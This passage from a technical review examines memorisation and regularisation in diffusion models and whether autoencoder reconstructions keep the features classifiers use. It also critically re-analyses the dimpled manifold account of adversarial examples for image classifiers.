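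Between these two points, the model generates good new images. The interval grows with the dataset, and by this rule it vanishes below about 330 faces. The delay persisted when every training step used the whole dataset, so it doesn't depend only on how often the network sees each face. With 32,768 faces, the held-out loss stayed close to the training loss even after 11 million steps.

Comparing the training and held-out losses also gives an early warning, since they separated well before the model began to generate copies. The separation was measured at low noise, where the two kinds of solution differ most, and averaging over all noise levels could hide it.

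Wider networks learned to generate good images sooner, but they also memorised sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues found that the smallest dataset that avoids memorisation hardly depended on network size if they stopped training as soon as the samples were good. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), larger diffusion models needed more CIFAR-10 images or church photographs to avoid memorising. The results are compatible, because a larger network has more time to memorise if training continues after its samples become good.

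Memorisation is rare in ordinary training runs on large datasets, and *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that even on CIFAR-10 it was difficult to find a setup that gave both reasonable images and eventual memorisation within a practical training budget. The same network might still memorise the same data if trained for longer. Stopping early does not always prevent memorisation either, since Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that plain autoencoders contracted towards their training images even when training stopped early.

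### Smoothing the score

A network that has not memorised has learned a smoother score than the exact score of its training set. Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain why this can help. Suppose that all the training images lie on a flat surface and that x is at distance D from it. The squared distance from x to any training image is D² plus the squared distance along the surface, so the log-density of the noisy training set is

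log p_σ(x) = (a part that depends only on the position along the surface) − D²/(2σ²) + constant.

Smoothing the score amounts to averaging this log-density over nearby points. This evens out the first part, which fills the gaps between training images, but changes the second part only by a constant, so the samples stay as close to the surface as before. Averaging the density itself would spread the samples off the surface in every direction.

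On a curved surface this is only approximately true, and the smoothing must be small compared with the surface's reach, the distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the surface. Farghly and colleagues applied different amounts of smoothing to the same training points on a wavy circle. Light smoothing reproduced the waves, stronger smoothing gave a plain circle, and very strong smoothing collapsed the samples to the centre. The regularisation therefore determined which surface the model learned. An adversarial example's measured distance from the learned surface depends partly on this choice.

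*Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that smoothing reduced the number of memorised samples, as counted by the nearest-neighbour ratio, from 128 in 1,000 to as few as 4. Most of the other samples lay between several training images, but that alone doesn't make them natural. A half-and-half blend of two photographs is equally far from both, so it wouldn't be counted as memorised either.

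### What agreement between two models can hide

Two models that agree may both be wrong. If each always returned the average face in its training set, they would agree almost perfectly. The disjoint-halves test measures variance, which is how much the result depends on the particular training images, but not bias, which is the error that remains with unlimited data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues and Guth and colleagues both make this distinction.

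*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) compares models trained on two separate sets of 30,000 faces, including linear denoisers, which use only the average face and the covariances between pixels. The linear denoisers from the two sets also produced visibly similar faces from the same noise, although these looked worse than a neural network's, especially around edges. Linear denoisers treat faces as following a Gaussian distribution, which real faces do not, so these two models learned similar distributions even though both are known to be wrong.

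Shared noise also contributes to the agreement. Besides the starting noise, many samplers add a little fresh noise at each step. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026) varied the two kinds of noise separately, using the face networks of Kadkhodaie and colleagues. It measured similarity as the cosine between images, which is 1 for images that are identical up to contrast. The cosine averaged 0.91 when the noise added during sampling was the same and 0.02 when it was different, while the starting noise had little effect.

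Low similarity with different noise is expected from a model that can generate many different faces. But two networks trained on only 500 butterfly pictures each also generated similar images when they shared the added noise, so similar samples are weak evidence that a training set is large enough. A more direct test is to give both networks the same noisy photographs and compare their outputs at each noise level.

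Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, compared two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 CelebA faces. At high noise, the networks removed noise in nearly the same direction, but at σ = 0.001 the cosine between their directions was only 0.55. Low noise levels matter most for robustness because adversarial perturbations are small, although 0.001 is only about a thirtieth of the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

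Pavlova and Wei also measured whether denoising brought a face closer to the clean original. Denoising barely helped at σ = 0.05, and at lower noise levels it moved the face further from the original. They conclude that diffusion models may struggle to remove adversarial perturbations, but they tested only random noise and did not measure robust accuracy.

This weakness at faint noise is probably not inherent in denoisers. Guth and colleagues trained their network on a range of noise levels with far more examples of faint noise, and it removed about 73% of the squared error at σ = 0.032 and 40% at σ = 0.0056. Pavlova and Wei's network learned from noise between 0 and 1, and they denoised in many steps. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute a similar weakness in one of their own networks to training that gave faint noise little weight. A robustness study should therefore also report the noise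 levels used in training as part of the regularisation.

### Sweeping both settings

Nobody can calculate the correct regularisation for photographs, so the practical course is to vary it and see whether the conclusion changes. For CIFAR-10, a modest sweep might use σ = 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 with training sets of 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 images. Training two models on disjoint sets for each combination would take 24 models. The largest size is half of the 50,000 training images, so the two sets don't need to overlap.

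Researchers should save each model at several points during training, since models trained on small datasets memorise them sooner. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) does this, comparing 512 generated images per model at successive points and averaging over 105 pairs of models. Training two models on the same images with different initial weights is also useful. If they disagree as much as models trained on disjoint sets do, more data may not help.

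For every model, one then compares the error on training images with the error on held-out images at each noise level. The two models in a pair should receive the same held-out photographs, both clean and adversarially perturbed, because models that agree on clean photographs may disagree on perturbed ones. Testing on unrelated images, such as noise or pictures of other subjects, shows whether a model copies any input.

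| Training and held-out error | The two models on held-out images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training error much lower | Disagree | Memorisation |
| Both low, and low on unrelated images too | Agree | Regularisation too weak |
| Both high | Agree | Regularisation too strong |
| Both low, but high on unrelated images | Agree | A usable model, which may still be biased |

Finally, one repeats the robustness measurement itself with every model. The linear denoiser shows how much the result can change. Suppose half of a perturbation's squared length lies in a direction where the data have variance 0.01, and half in a direction where they don't vary. If the part that the denoiser removes counts as off-manifold, then for the same data and perturbation, the off-manifold share of the squared length is 50% at σ² = 0.0001, 62.5% at σ² = 0.01 and 99% at σ² = 1. Someone who used only σ² =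 1 would conclude that the perturbation was almost entirely off-manifold.

Such a study should therefore report the range of results over all the usable models, as well as the results for the excluded models. If the conclusion holds over the whole range and for both halves of the data, it probably doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting or a particular set of training images. All the models could still share a bias, especially if they have the same architecture, so at least one should have a different design.

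No published robustness study appears to have varied regularisation and dataset size together in this way and reported how its conclusion changed. Pavlova and Wei come close, with disjoint training sets of 1 to 100,000 faces and three training objectives, but they measured denoising and the accuracy of the score, and used no classifier.

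## Testing whether reconstructions keep the features classifiers use

Strong regularisation erases directions in which images vary little, and a classifier may depend on those directions. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested this on TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They calculated the principal directions of the images and removed some from every image before training a classifier. The classifier reached 45% test accuracy when they kept the highest-variance directions, which together held 90% of the variance, and 55% when they kept the lowest-variance directions, which held only 20%.

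An autoencoder that minimises squared error preserves the high-variance directions first. Its reconstructions can therefore retain 90% of the variance and still lose much of the information that distinguishes classes.

The comparison is between unequal numbers of directions. In natural images, variance falls steeply from one principal direction to the next, so relatively few directions account for most of the variance, and the bottom 20% is spread across nearly all the rest. The result shows that squared error is a poor guide to how much class information a reconstruction retains, but it doesn't show that a single low-variance direction is more informative than a single high-variance one.

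### Measuring the mismatch

To measure how far reconstruction and classification conflict, Balestriero and LeCun analysed a linear encoder V whose k-value code serves both a linear decoder Z and a linear classifier W. Let each column of X be a training image and each column of Y its label, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training minimises

‖WᵀVᵀX − Y‖² + λ‖ZᵀVᵀX − X‖²,

where λ sets the importance of reconstruction. With λ near zero, the encoder serves only the classifier. As λ grows without limit, the solution approaches PCA, which keeps the k directions of greatest variance. The two goals are fully aligned if the best encoder is the same for every λ, which never happened on real data. The measure of partial alignment is

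alignment(k) = Σ ‖YᵀYuⱼ‖² for j from 1 to k, divided by the same sum over all directions,

where uⱼ lists the positions of all the training images along the j-th principal direction, scaled to length 1. If the classes are equally large, this is the share of the usable label information that a linear classifier can still get from the top k directions.

For example, suppose that images vary in brightness with variance 1 and in a faint stripe pattern with variance 0.01, and that only the stripes depend on the class. With k = 1, PCA keeps the brightness and discards the stripes. The reconstruction loses only 1% of the variance, but the alignment is 0.

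In tests on seven datasets, alignment was high for images without backgrounds, even when k was only 20% of n, the number of pixel values. This is probably because the object causes most of the variation in such images, while in photographs much of it comes from the background. Alignment was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar images but a tenth as many classes. On TinyImagenet, alignment rose only in proportion to k and reached 1 only at k = n, where an autoencoder can copy its input. A stand-in that keeps class information on handwritten digits may therefore lose it on photographs.

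The linear analysis is exact for nonlinear encoders if the decoder is linear, and it also describes the start of training for any decoder. In experiments with nonlinear autoencoders, the high-variance directions again appeared first in the reconstructions, and the low-variance ones took exponentially longer. Stopping training early to limit memorisation can therefore leave the reconstructions without details that classifiers need.

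Balestriero and LeCun also compared pairs of autoencoders on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The two networks in a pair had the same architecture, but one also had to support a classifier that used its code. Their reconstruction errors were practically the same on training and test images. Yet at a given error, the accuracy of a classifier that used the code ranged from 50% to almost 90%. These classifiers used the codes, so their accuracy doesn't show how a classifier would perform on the reconstructed images.

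### Masking and Gaussian noise

Training an autoencoder to remove Gaussian noise does not make its code more useful to a classifier, at least in the linear case. Suppose the data have variance s² in some principal direction and the noise has variance σ². Including that direction in the code reduces the average squared error by

s⁴ / (s² + σ²).

This is larger for directions with more variance at every noise level, so the encoder chooses the same k directions as it would without noise. It shrinks some of them more than others, but a classifier trained on the code can undo the shrinkage by rescaling.

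A classifier trained on ordinary photographs cannot rescale the directions in a reconstructed image, so it has to use whatever remains of each one. Gaussian noise can therefore remove useful detail from the images even when it does not harm the code.

Masking hides random patches and trains the network to restore them. This can change which directions the encoder keeps. Suppose a quarter of the patches remain visible. A pattern confined to one patch and unrelated to the rest of the image can't be recovered when that patch is hidden, so encoding it reduces the error by only a quarter of its variance. If a pattern varies together across 64 patches, the visible ones nearly always reveal it, and encoding it reduces the error by about 96% of its variance. Masking therefore favours extended patterns over local ones with similar variance.

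Masking helps only if the extended patterns contain more of the class information. Balestriero and LeCun calculated that masking improved alignment on CIFAR-100 but reduced it on a dataset of Arabic digits unless the patches were single pixels. The best patch size also varied between datasets. Anyone who trains a stand-in with masking still has to check which features it keeps.

### Robust and non-robust features

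Robustness researchers need to know whether a stand-in keeps the patterns that adversarial perturbations exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these patterns are real properties of natural images. They define a feature as a function f that computes a number from an image. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = 1, a feature is useful if

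E[y · f(x)] > 0,

and it is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0, with the minimum over all allowed δ.

A non-robust feature predicts the class well on ordinary images, but people usually can't see it, and a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with the class.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that such features exist by perturbing each training image until a classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabeling it as that class. Most of the new labels looked wrong to people, but a new classifier trained on these images did well on ordinary test photographs. The visible content no longer predicted the labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in natural images of the chosen classes.

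Other papers dispute how general or meaningful these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than accidents of a dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as ordinary features, because if they were, we would expect to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial examples, which it calls adversarial bugs, may use no such features and only exploit blind spots in one network's weights.

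A good model of natural images should remove adversarial bugs but keep non-robust features, because those features are part of natural variation. If a stand-in drops these features, adversarial examples that use them will look off-manifold by construction.

Suppose a faint pattern has a value of about 0.3 in cat photographs and about −0.3 in dog photographs, with a little variation between images. An attacker can change the cat value to the dog value with a displacement of 0.6, well below the Euclidean norm of 1.74 that the usual CIFAR-10 limit allows. The new value is natural for a dog, but if the autoencoder keeps only 1% of any displacement along this pattern, 99% of the perturbation will appear to lie off the manifold. This problem can affect any study that uses an autoencoder to split perturbations into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, including the dimpled manifold study, so researchers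 should check whether natural photographs also differ along the directions that their model removes.

### Four tests

The simplest test is to run a fixed classifier, trained on ordinary photographs, on reconstructions of held-out images. If its accuracy stays the same, the reconstructions still contain enough information for it to recognise the classes. If its accuracy falls, the autoencoder may have removed useful information or added blur or other artefacts that the classifier never saw in training. Testing an adversarially trained classifier too is useful because it should rely more on robust features. If only the ordinary classifier's accuracy falls, this suggests that the autoencoder removed non-robust features, although artefacts could have the same effect.

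Retraining can help show whether a classifier does worse on reconstructions because they have lost class information or because they contain unfamiliar artefacts. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 90% on originals and 70% on reconstructions. Researchers can then train a new classifier on reconstructed training images. If it reaches 89% on reconstructed test images, the reconstructions kept nearly all the class information, and the old classifier failed because the artefacts were unfamiliar. If it reaches only 71%, the reconstructions have probably lost the information.

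Researchers should also test the new classifier on original photographs. It can only have learned features that the reconstructions contain, so high accuracy on originals shows that those features are real and not artefacts of the decoder. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the reconstructions may lack important features, or the classifier may rely on artefacts or be confused by fine detail it never saw in training.

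Comparing a classifier's outputs on each original and its reconstruction can reveal changes that equal overall accuracy hides. If the classifier is right on 90% of originals and 90% of reconstructions but makes its errors on different images, its answers agree for only 80% of the pairs. Comparing the full set of probabilities is more sensitive than comparing labels, because a feature can lose half its strength without changing the most probable class. Adding random noise as large as the reconstruction error to the originals provides a useful baseline.

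The fourth test uses a small signal h that the researchers already know. They add it to a photograph and calculate the fraction that survives:

a = (r(x + h) − r(x)) · h / ‖h‖².

A value of 1 means the model keeps the signal, and 0 means the model erases it. The signal has to be natural, since a good model should remove an unnatural one. Researchers can ensure this by adding h to every cat image and subtracting it from every dog image before they train the autoencoder. The signal is then part of the data distribution, and they know its size and its relation to the class. Small printed text is another option, because a recognition program can check whether it is still legible.

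| Test | What success shows | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier on reconstructions | The classifier can still recognise the classes | The loss of one feature when others are sufficient |
| Classifier retrained on reconstructions, tested on originals | The reconstructions contain features that also work on photographs | The loss of features that duplicate others |
| Agreement of outputs, image by image | The classifier responds to each reconstruction much as it does to the original | Features that only other classifiers use |
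| Survival of a known small signal | The model keeps signals of that kind and size | Every other kind of signal |

### A retraining test on modern autoencoders

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, ran the retraining test with the autoencoders of three text-to-image models. They trained classifiers on reconstructions of 100,000 ImageNet photographs from 200 classes and tested them on unaltered photographs. They repeated the test with filters that left only fine detail or only coarse structure.

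| Training images | Accuracy, unfiltered | Accuracy, fine detail only | Accuracy, coarse structure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 reconstructions | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL reconstructions | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| FLUX reconstructions | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

Accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points with fine detail alone, but by only two or three with unfiltered images, because the coarse structure largely made up for the damage to the detail. The unfiltered result alone would therefore make the reconstructions seem nearly as good as photographs. This damage could easily affect a robustness study, because an attacker can target fine detail even when a classifier doesn't need it. The figures don't show how much of the fall in accuracy is due to missing detail and how much to artefacts that the new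 classifiers learned to use.

### What pixel error and FID measure

Developers of autoencoders usually report other scores, such as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values from 0 to 1, PSNR equals −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared error, so higher values are better. Changing every value by 8/255, the usual limit for attacks on CIFAR-10, gives a PSNR of 30.1 decibels. An autoencoder with a lower PSNR therefore typically changes a photograph by more, in Euclidean norm, than an attacker could within that limit.

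The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of images. A pretrained network converts every image into a list of features, and the score compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)).

rFID is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between a set of original images and their reconstructions, and lower values are better. It does not depend on which reconstruction belongs to which original. If an autoencoder shuffled a collection of photographs, so that each input came back as a different photograph from the collection, the rFID would be exactly 0.

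### Classifier accuracy and the size of the code

Some recent autoencoders let the user choose how much of the code to keep. In *ChannelTok*, Paul, Bansal and Goldstein (2026) divide the code into up to 512 tokens and train the decoder to work even with only the first few. They reconstructed the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and classified the reconstructions with DINOv2, a pretrained image network. As the number of tokens increased, DINOv2's accuracy rose steadily and the other scores improved too, with rFID falling from 12.60 at 64 tokens to 2.92 at 512.

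Paul and colleagues conclude that visual quality and class information improve together. But they compare one model with itself, and almost any score should improve when the decoder receives more information. Even with all 512 tokens, the PSNR was only 19.6 decibels, a typical error of about 27/255 per pixel value. Rising accuracy is not evidence that the reconstructions keep patterns a third of that size.

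The number of tokens needed to reach a set level of perceptual similarity also varied between classes. Airships, parachutes and nematodes needed 56 to 87 tokens on average, while the most complex classes, such as coral fungus and toyshops, needed 392 to 494. A fixed number of tokens, like a fixed latent size, would therefore lose more detail from some classes than from others.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *"Principal Components" Enable A New Language of Images*, used a diffusion model as the decoder of their autoencoder, Semanticist. They tested its reconstructions with zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the class description that best matches each image without training on the dataset. They compared four versions of the model, each of which encoded an image as 4,096 values divided into 16 to 256 tokens. In all four, accuracy rose with the number of tokens used. Versions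 with fewer, larger tokens needed fewer of them to reach a given accuracy, as expected when each token contains more values, but smaller tokens gave a better final rFID.

A diffusion decoder makes classifier accuracy harder to interpret because it can invent plausible detail. Wen and colleagues briefly showed people images decoded from only the first two tokens, alongside images that a text-to-image model had generated from a caption of the original. People judged the two about equally close to the original. An image generated from a caption may be easy to classify even though details such as whiskers and fur are invented. Good accuracy on such images therefore shows that they preserve the class, but it doesn't show that they preserve the faint patterns in the original photograph.

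FID can miss the same substitution. Paul and colleagues also tested FlexTok, another autoencoder with a generative decoder. Its rFID stayed between 2.83 and 3.81 whatever the number of tokens, but its PSNR rose from 14.2 decibels with 32 tokens to 19.2 with 256, which means the typical pixel error fell from about 49/255 to 28/255. The reconstructions looked realistic as a set even when they differed greatly from their originals.

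### Text and faces

Text and faces are known signals that are small but natural. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 6,000 images with 76,126 pieces of text and 6,398 images with 17,700 faces for *TokBench*. They kept only text that a recognition program read correctly in the originals, so errors in reading the reconstructions are mainly due to the reconstruction. For faces, they measured image-by-image agreement as the cosine similarity between the features that a face-recognition network extracted from the original and from the reconstruction.

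They also shrank the images to the autoencoders' input size and enlarged them again without reconstructing them. At 256 by 256 pixels, the program read 86.1% of the small text correctly after this resizing. Reconstruction with the best autoencoder, from FLUX.1, reduced accuracy to 50.7%, and the one from Stable Diffusion XL reduced it to 6.9%. Most models with quantised codes scored below 5%.

These differences make the retraining results more puzzling. The FLUX autoencoder preserved small text about seven times as often as the one from Stable Diffusion XL, but classifiers trained on fine detail from the two autoencoders were almost equally accurate, at 37.7% and 37.1%. An autoencoder that preserves one kind of detail better therefore doesn't necessarily preserve other kinds better.

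Wu and colleagues added 230,000 images containing text to the training data of two autoencoders, but this made little difference. Accuracy on text of all sizes rose from 3.0% to 3.9% for the autoencoder that compressed each side of the image by a factor of 16, and from 26.0% to 27.5% for the one that compressed it by a factor of 8. The compression factor mattered far more than the extra data.

Pixel error sometimes ranked models in the wrong order. The autoencoder OmniTokenizer had a larger pixel error than the autoencoder of the image generator VAR (a PSNR of 15.2 decibels against 20.0), but it preserved more text of all sizes (20.6% against 15.7%) and had a higher average face similarity (0.37 against 0.23). OmniTokenizer's PSNR stayed near 15 even at higher resolutions, which suggests an overall shift in colour or brightness. Such a shift adds a large pixel error but leaves letters legible.

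Yue, Wei and colleagues used the same tests on newer models in *RoAR-VAE* (2026). Their autoencoder, also called RoAR-VAE, learns codes from which other networks can recover the image and its main features even after noise corrupts the code. The table's PSNR and rFID columns use ImageNet photographs and the other two use TokBench, all at 256 by 256 pixels.

| Autoencoder | PSNR (decibels) | rFID | Small text read correctly | Similarity of small faces |
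|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoAR-VAE | 32.9 | 0.13 | 69.0% | 0.65 |
| FLUX.2 | 31.5 | 0.11 | 67.3% | 0.63 |
| FLUX.1 | 31.1 | 0.17 | 52.1% | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.6 | 0.20 | 37.3% | 0.43 |
| VA-VAE | 26.3 | 0.29 | 7.1% | 0.22 |
| PAE | 25.9 | 0.26 | 3.3% | 0.19 |
| VTP | 25.8 | 0.35 | 0.1% | 0.10 |

PSNR ranks these seven models in the same order as text accuracy, and rFID ranks them in nearly the same order. But neither score indicates how much text is lost. All the rFID values are low, including VTP's 0.35, even though VTP makes practically all small text illegible. PAE and VTP differ by only 0.15 decibels in PSNR, but PAE preserves about 24 times as much small text.

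Models that are good for generating images may not preserve detail when they reconstruct them. VA-VAE, PAE and VTP have codes designed to be easy for a diffusion model to learn. With equal training, generators that used these codes scored higher than one that used FLUX.1's, although FLUX.1 preserved far more detail. RoAR-VAE did well at both generation and reconstruction. A researcher who chooses a stand-in because its samples are good should therefore test its reconstructions separately.

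FID is also a poor measure of how much class information a code contains. In *IDEAL*, Chen, Diao and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders from different layers of one pretrained image network and measured how well a linear classifier could use the features decoded from each code. Its accuracy rose from 28.7% for the 8th layer to 83.4% for the 24th, while the rFID of the reconstructed images got slightly worse, from 0.69 to 0.85. As with Balestriero and LeCun's paired autoencoders, these accuracies were measured on internal features, not on the reconstructed images.

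### A direct test for non-robust features

TokBench tests how well reconstructions preserve letters and faces, which people can see, so success on it does not show that a model keeps non-robust features. Even RoAR-VAE, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.9 decibels, has a typical error of about 6/255 per pixel value, which is large enough to remove many patterns that an attacker could use.

A more direct test uses the relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues. Researchers can perturb each CIFAR-10 training image towards a random class, relabel it as that class and pass it through the stand-in. They then train one classifier on the relabelled images and another on their reconstructions, and test both on ordinary photographs. If the first does well and the second scores close to 10%, which is chance level, the stand-in has probably removed the non-robust features. It should have kept them,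 since they helped to classify ordinary photographs. Patterns that only exploit one network's flaws don't affect the result, because they would not help a new classifier recognise photographs.

Reconstruction artefacts could also make the second classifier fail. To check this, researchers can train a third classifier on reconstructions of unperturbed images with their correct labels. If this third classifier does well on ordinary photographs, artefacts alone are unlikely to explain the failure. If the second classifier scores well above chance but below the first, the stand-in has kept some of the non-robust features, and a perturbation that uses the others will still appear to lie off the manifold.

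## Splitting a perturbation into on-manifold and off-manifold parts

With an autoencoder, researchers can split an adversarial perturbation into a part along the surface it has learned and a part perpendicular to that surface. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, did this on three datasets and concluded that adversarial perturbations are roughly perpendicular to the image manifold. Their perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the learned surface, but so are almost all vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions, and on two of the three datasets a random vector would have been even closer to perpendicular.

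### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues made these measurements to test the dimpled manifold model, their explanation of adversarial examples. It concerns the decision boundary, the set of images where a classifier switches from one class to another.

The image manifold can be pictured as a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with cats and dogs scattered across it. In the dimpled manifold model, training produces a decision boundary that lies almost flat against the sheet, dipping just below each cat and rising just above each dog, rather than a vertical wall that winds between them. The classifier labels everything above the boundary a cat and everything below it a dog. An attacker can therefore get a cat classified as a dog by moving it a tiny distance straight down, off the sheet, even though the nearest real dog is far away.

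The argument is that such a boundary is easier to learn. Training starts from a random boundary and pushes it up or down wherever it misclassifies an image. If the classifier's confidence changes steeply in the vertical direction, shallow dimples are enough, whereas a wall-like boundary would need many sharp turns to separate scattered clusters. The same steepness also puts an adversarial example close to every image.

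The model would also explain several other observations. Under this model, perturbations look like noise because they do not point towards real images of the new class. Adversarial training lowers accuracy because it requires deeper dimples and therefore sharper bends. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled adversarial examples could train a working classifier because they lead to almost the same boundary as the original images.

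Shamir and colleagues make three testable claims: natural images lie on a manifold with far fewer than n dimensions, decision boundaries pass very close to it, and the classifier's confidence changes fastest in a direction roughly perpendicular to it. They take the first claim from earlier work. They treat the second as equivalent to the known fact that almost every natural image has an adversarial example nearby, but that fact shows only that the boundary is near each image, which any theory of adversarial examples must imply.

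They also tracked the average distance from 100 CIFAR-10 images to the boundary during training. The distance fell and then levelled off, which fits a boundary that first clings to the manifold and then forms dimples. But a boundary could come close to the images without following the manifold between them, so the case for the model rests mainly on the third claim.

### Projecting onto the local plane

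To test the third claim, one needs to know which way the surface runs near a given image x. Shamir and colleagues estimated this from an autoencoder:

1. Encode x to get a code c of k values, and decode c to get the reconstruction x′.
2. Add a small amount to the first code value, decode again and subtract x′. Call the difference s₁. Do the same for each of the other code values.
3. Use the flat plane that s₁, …, sₖ span as an approximation to the surface near x.
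4. Project the perturbation δ onto this plane.

If S is the matrix with columns s₁, …, sₖ, the two parts of the perturbation are

δ_on = S(SᵀS)⁻¹Sᵀδ and δ_off = δ − δ_on.

The norm ratio R = ‖δ‖ / ‖δ_on‖ summarises the split. It is 1 if the perturbation lies in the plane and grows without limit as the perturbation becomes perpendicular to the plane. For example, if the first two of three coordinate axes span the plane and δ = (0.03, 0.04, 0.12), then ‖δ‖ = 0.13, ‖δ_on‖ = 0.05 and R = 2.6.

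A very small change to one code value changes the image in proportion to the matching column of the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) explains that these columns span the surface's tangent plane if they are linearly independent. If some code values have redundant effects, the plane has fewer dimensions than there are code values.

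With larger nudges, the curvature of the surface introduces error. Nudging each value both up and down and taking the difference cancels most of it. *GeoEdit* (2026) applies the same idea to a diffusion model, which has no short code to nudge. It generates images from slightly different starting noise and takes the main directions in which they vary as the local plane.

### The random-vector baseline

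Shamir and colleagues first used artificial images that lay on a known surface. They turned 128 random values into 3,072 pixel values, trained a network to separate two classes and measured a single attack step. With a linear mapping from values to pixels, R was 1.0001, so the step lay almost entirely within the surface. R was about 33 with a trigonometric mapping and about 18 with a polynomial one.

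The baseline for these ratios is a random vector, such as Gaussian noise. It has about √(k/n) of its length in a k-dimensional plane, so its norm ratio is about √(n/k), which is 4.9 for these images. The two nonlinear mappings gave perturbations much closer to perpendicular than a random vector would be, which is good evidence that networks can behave as the model predicts.

The autoencoders for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had latent sizes of 16, 128 and 3,584. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder was trained only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks. On these two datasets, only correctly classified images from those classes were attacked.

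| Dataset | R, adversarial | R, random vector | Squared length in the plane, adversarial | Squared length in the plane, random vector | Share of the effect from the on-manifold part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 | 7.4% | 2.0% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 | 3.3% | 2.4% | 2% |

The squared-length shares are 1/R². For the adversarial perturbations they are approximate, because R is an average over images. The adversarial ratio is slightly larger than the random one on CIFAR-10 and smaller on the other two datasets. The adversarial perturbations were about 74, 80 and 80 degrees from the plane on the three datasets, while random vectors would be at about 82, 78 and 81 degrees.

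Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that most vectors are almost perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface, so only a ratio above the ratio for a random vector indicates a preference for off-manifold directions. They suggest that the MNIST ratio is low because a linear classifier can separate the digits well, as in their linear experiment. For photographs, they put more weight on the small share of the effect. They define the effect as the rise in the new class's score relative to the original class's.

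But the effect shares largely repeat the norm ratios. Suppose the classifier is nearly linear around the image, with gradient w, and the perturbation points along w, the most efficient direction. The on-manifold part then contributes the fraction

(w·δ_on) / (w·δ) = ‖δ_on‖² / ‖δ‖² = 1/R²

of the effect. This predicts shares of 7.4%, 3.2% and 3.3%, close to the measured 8%, 4% and 2%. A randomly oriented plane would give 2.0%, 4.2% and 2.4%. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the on-manifold part therefore had about as much effect as one would expect if the plane had nothing to do with natural images. On MNIST it had about four times as much.

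### Attacks confined to the plane

In a second experiment, Shamir and colleagues ran a standard gradient attack but projected every step either onto the plane or perpendicular to it. Off-manifold attacks needed only 101% to 103% of the unconstrained distance, while on-manifold attacks needed 364%, 623% and 570%.

These figures also need a baseline, since almost any restriction to a few directions makes an attack harder. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied classifiers with linear or only slightly curved decision boundaries. They proved that the shortest successful perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional input space is about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, confirmed this scaling by confining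 attacks to random subspaces on the same three datasets. When they limited the perturbation's Euclidean norm, an attack's success rate depended almost entirely on that limit multiplied by √(m/n).

For a nearly linear classifier, an attack within any given plane needs R times the unconstrained distance. The norm ratios from the first experiment therefore predict the results of the second:

| Dataset | On-manifold attack, measured | Predicted from R | Expected for a random plane |
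|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 364% | 368% | 700% |
| CIFAR-10 | 623% | 559% | 489% |
| ImageNet | 570% | 550% | 648% |

The same calculation gives 104%, 102% and 102% for the off-manifold attacks, within about a percentage point of the measured values. The norm ratios, the effect shares and the attack distances are therefore essentially three measurements of the same angle. On MNIST, the on-manifold attack needed only about half the distance that an attack in a random plane would. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where it needed more distance than the random attack would.

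Even the CIFAR-10 figure is rough, because the on-manifold attack took steps of length 1.2 and stopped as soon as the label changed. The average distance was 1.87, so many attacks must have succeeded after one or two steps and may have gone well past the decision boundary. The unconstrained attack had a similar problem, with steps of 0.12 and an average distance of 0.3.

On MNIST, some on-manifold attacks changed the digit itself. One added a loop to a 7, and Shamir and colleagues say the result looks like a 9 to a person. Such an attack doesn't reveal a classifier error, so it shouldn't count towards the distance needed to fool the classifier.

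### Reconstruction error compared with perturbation size

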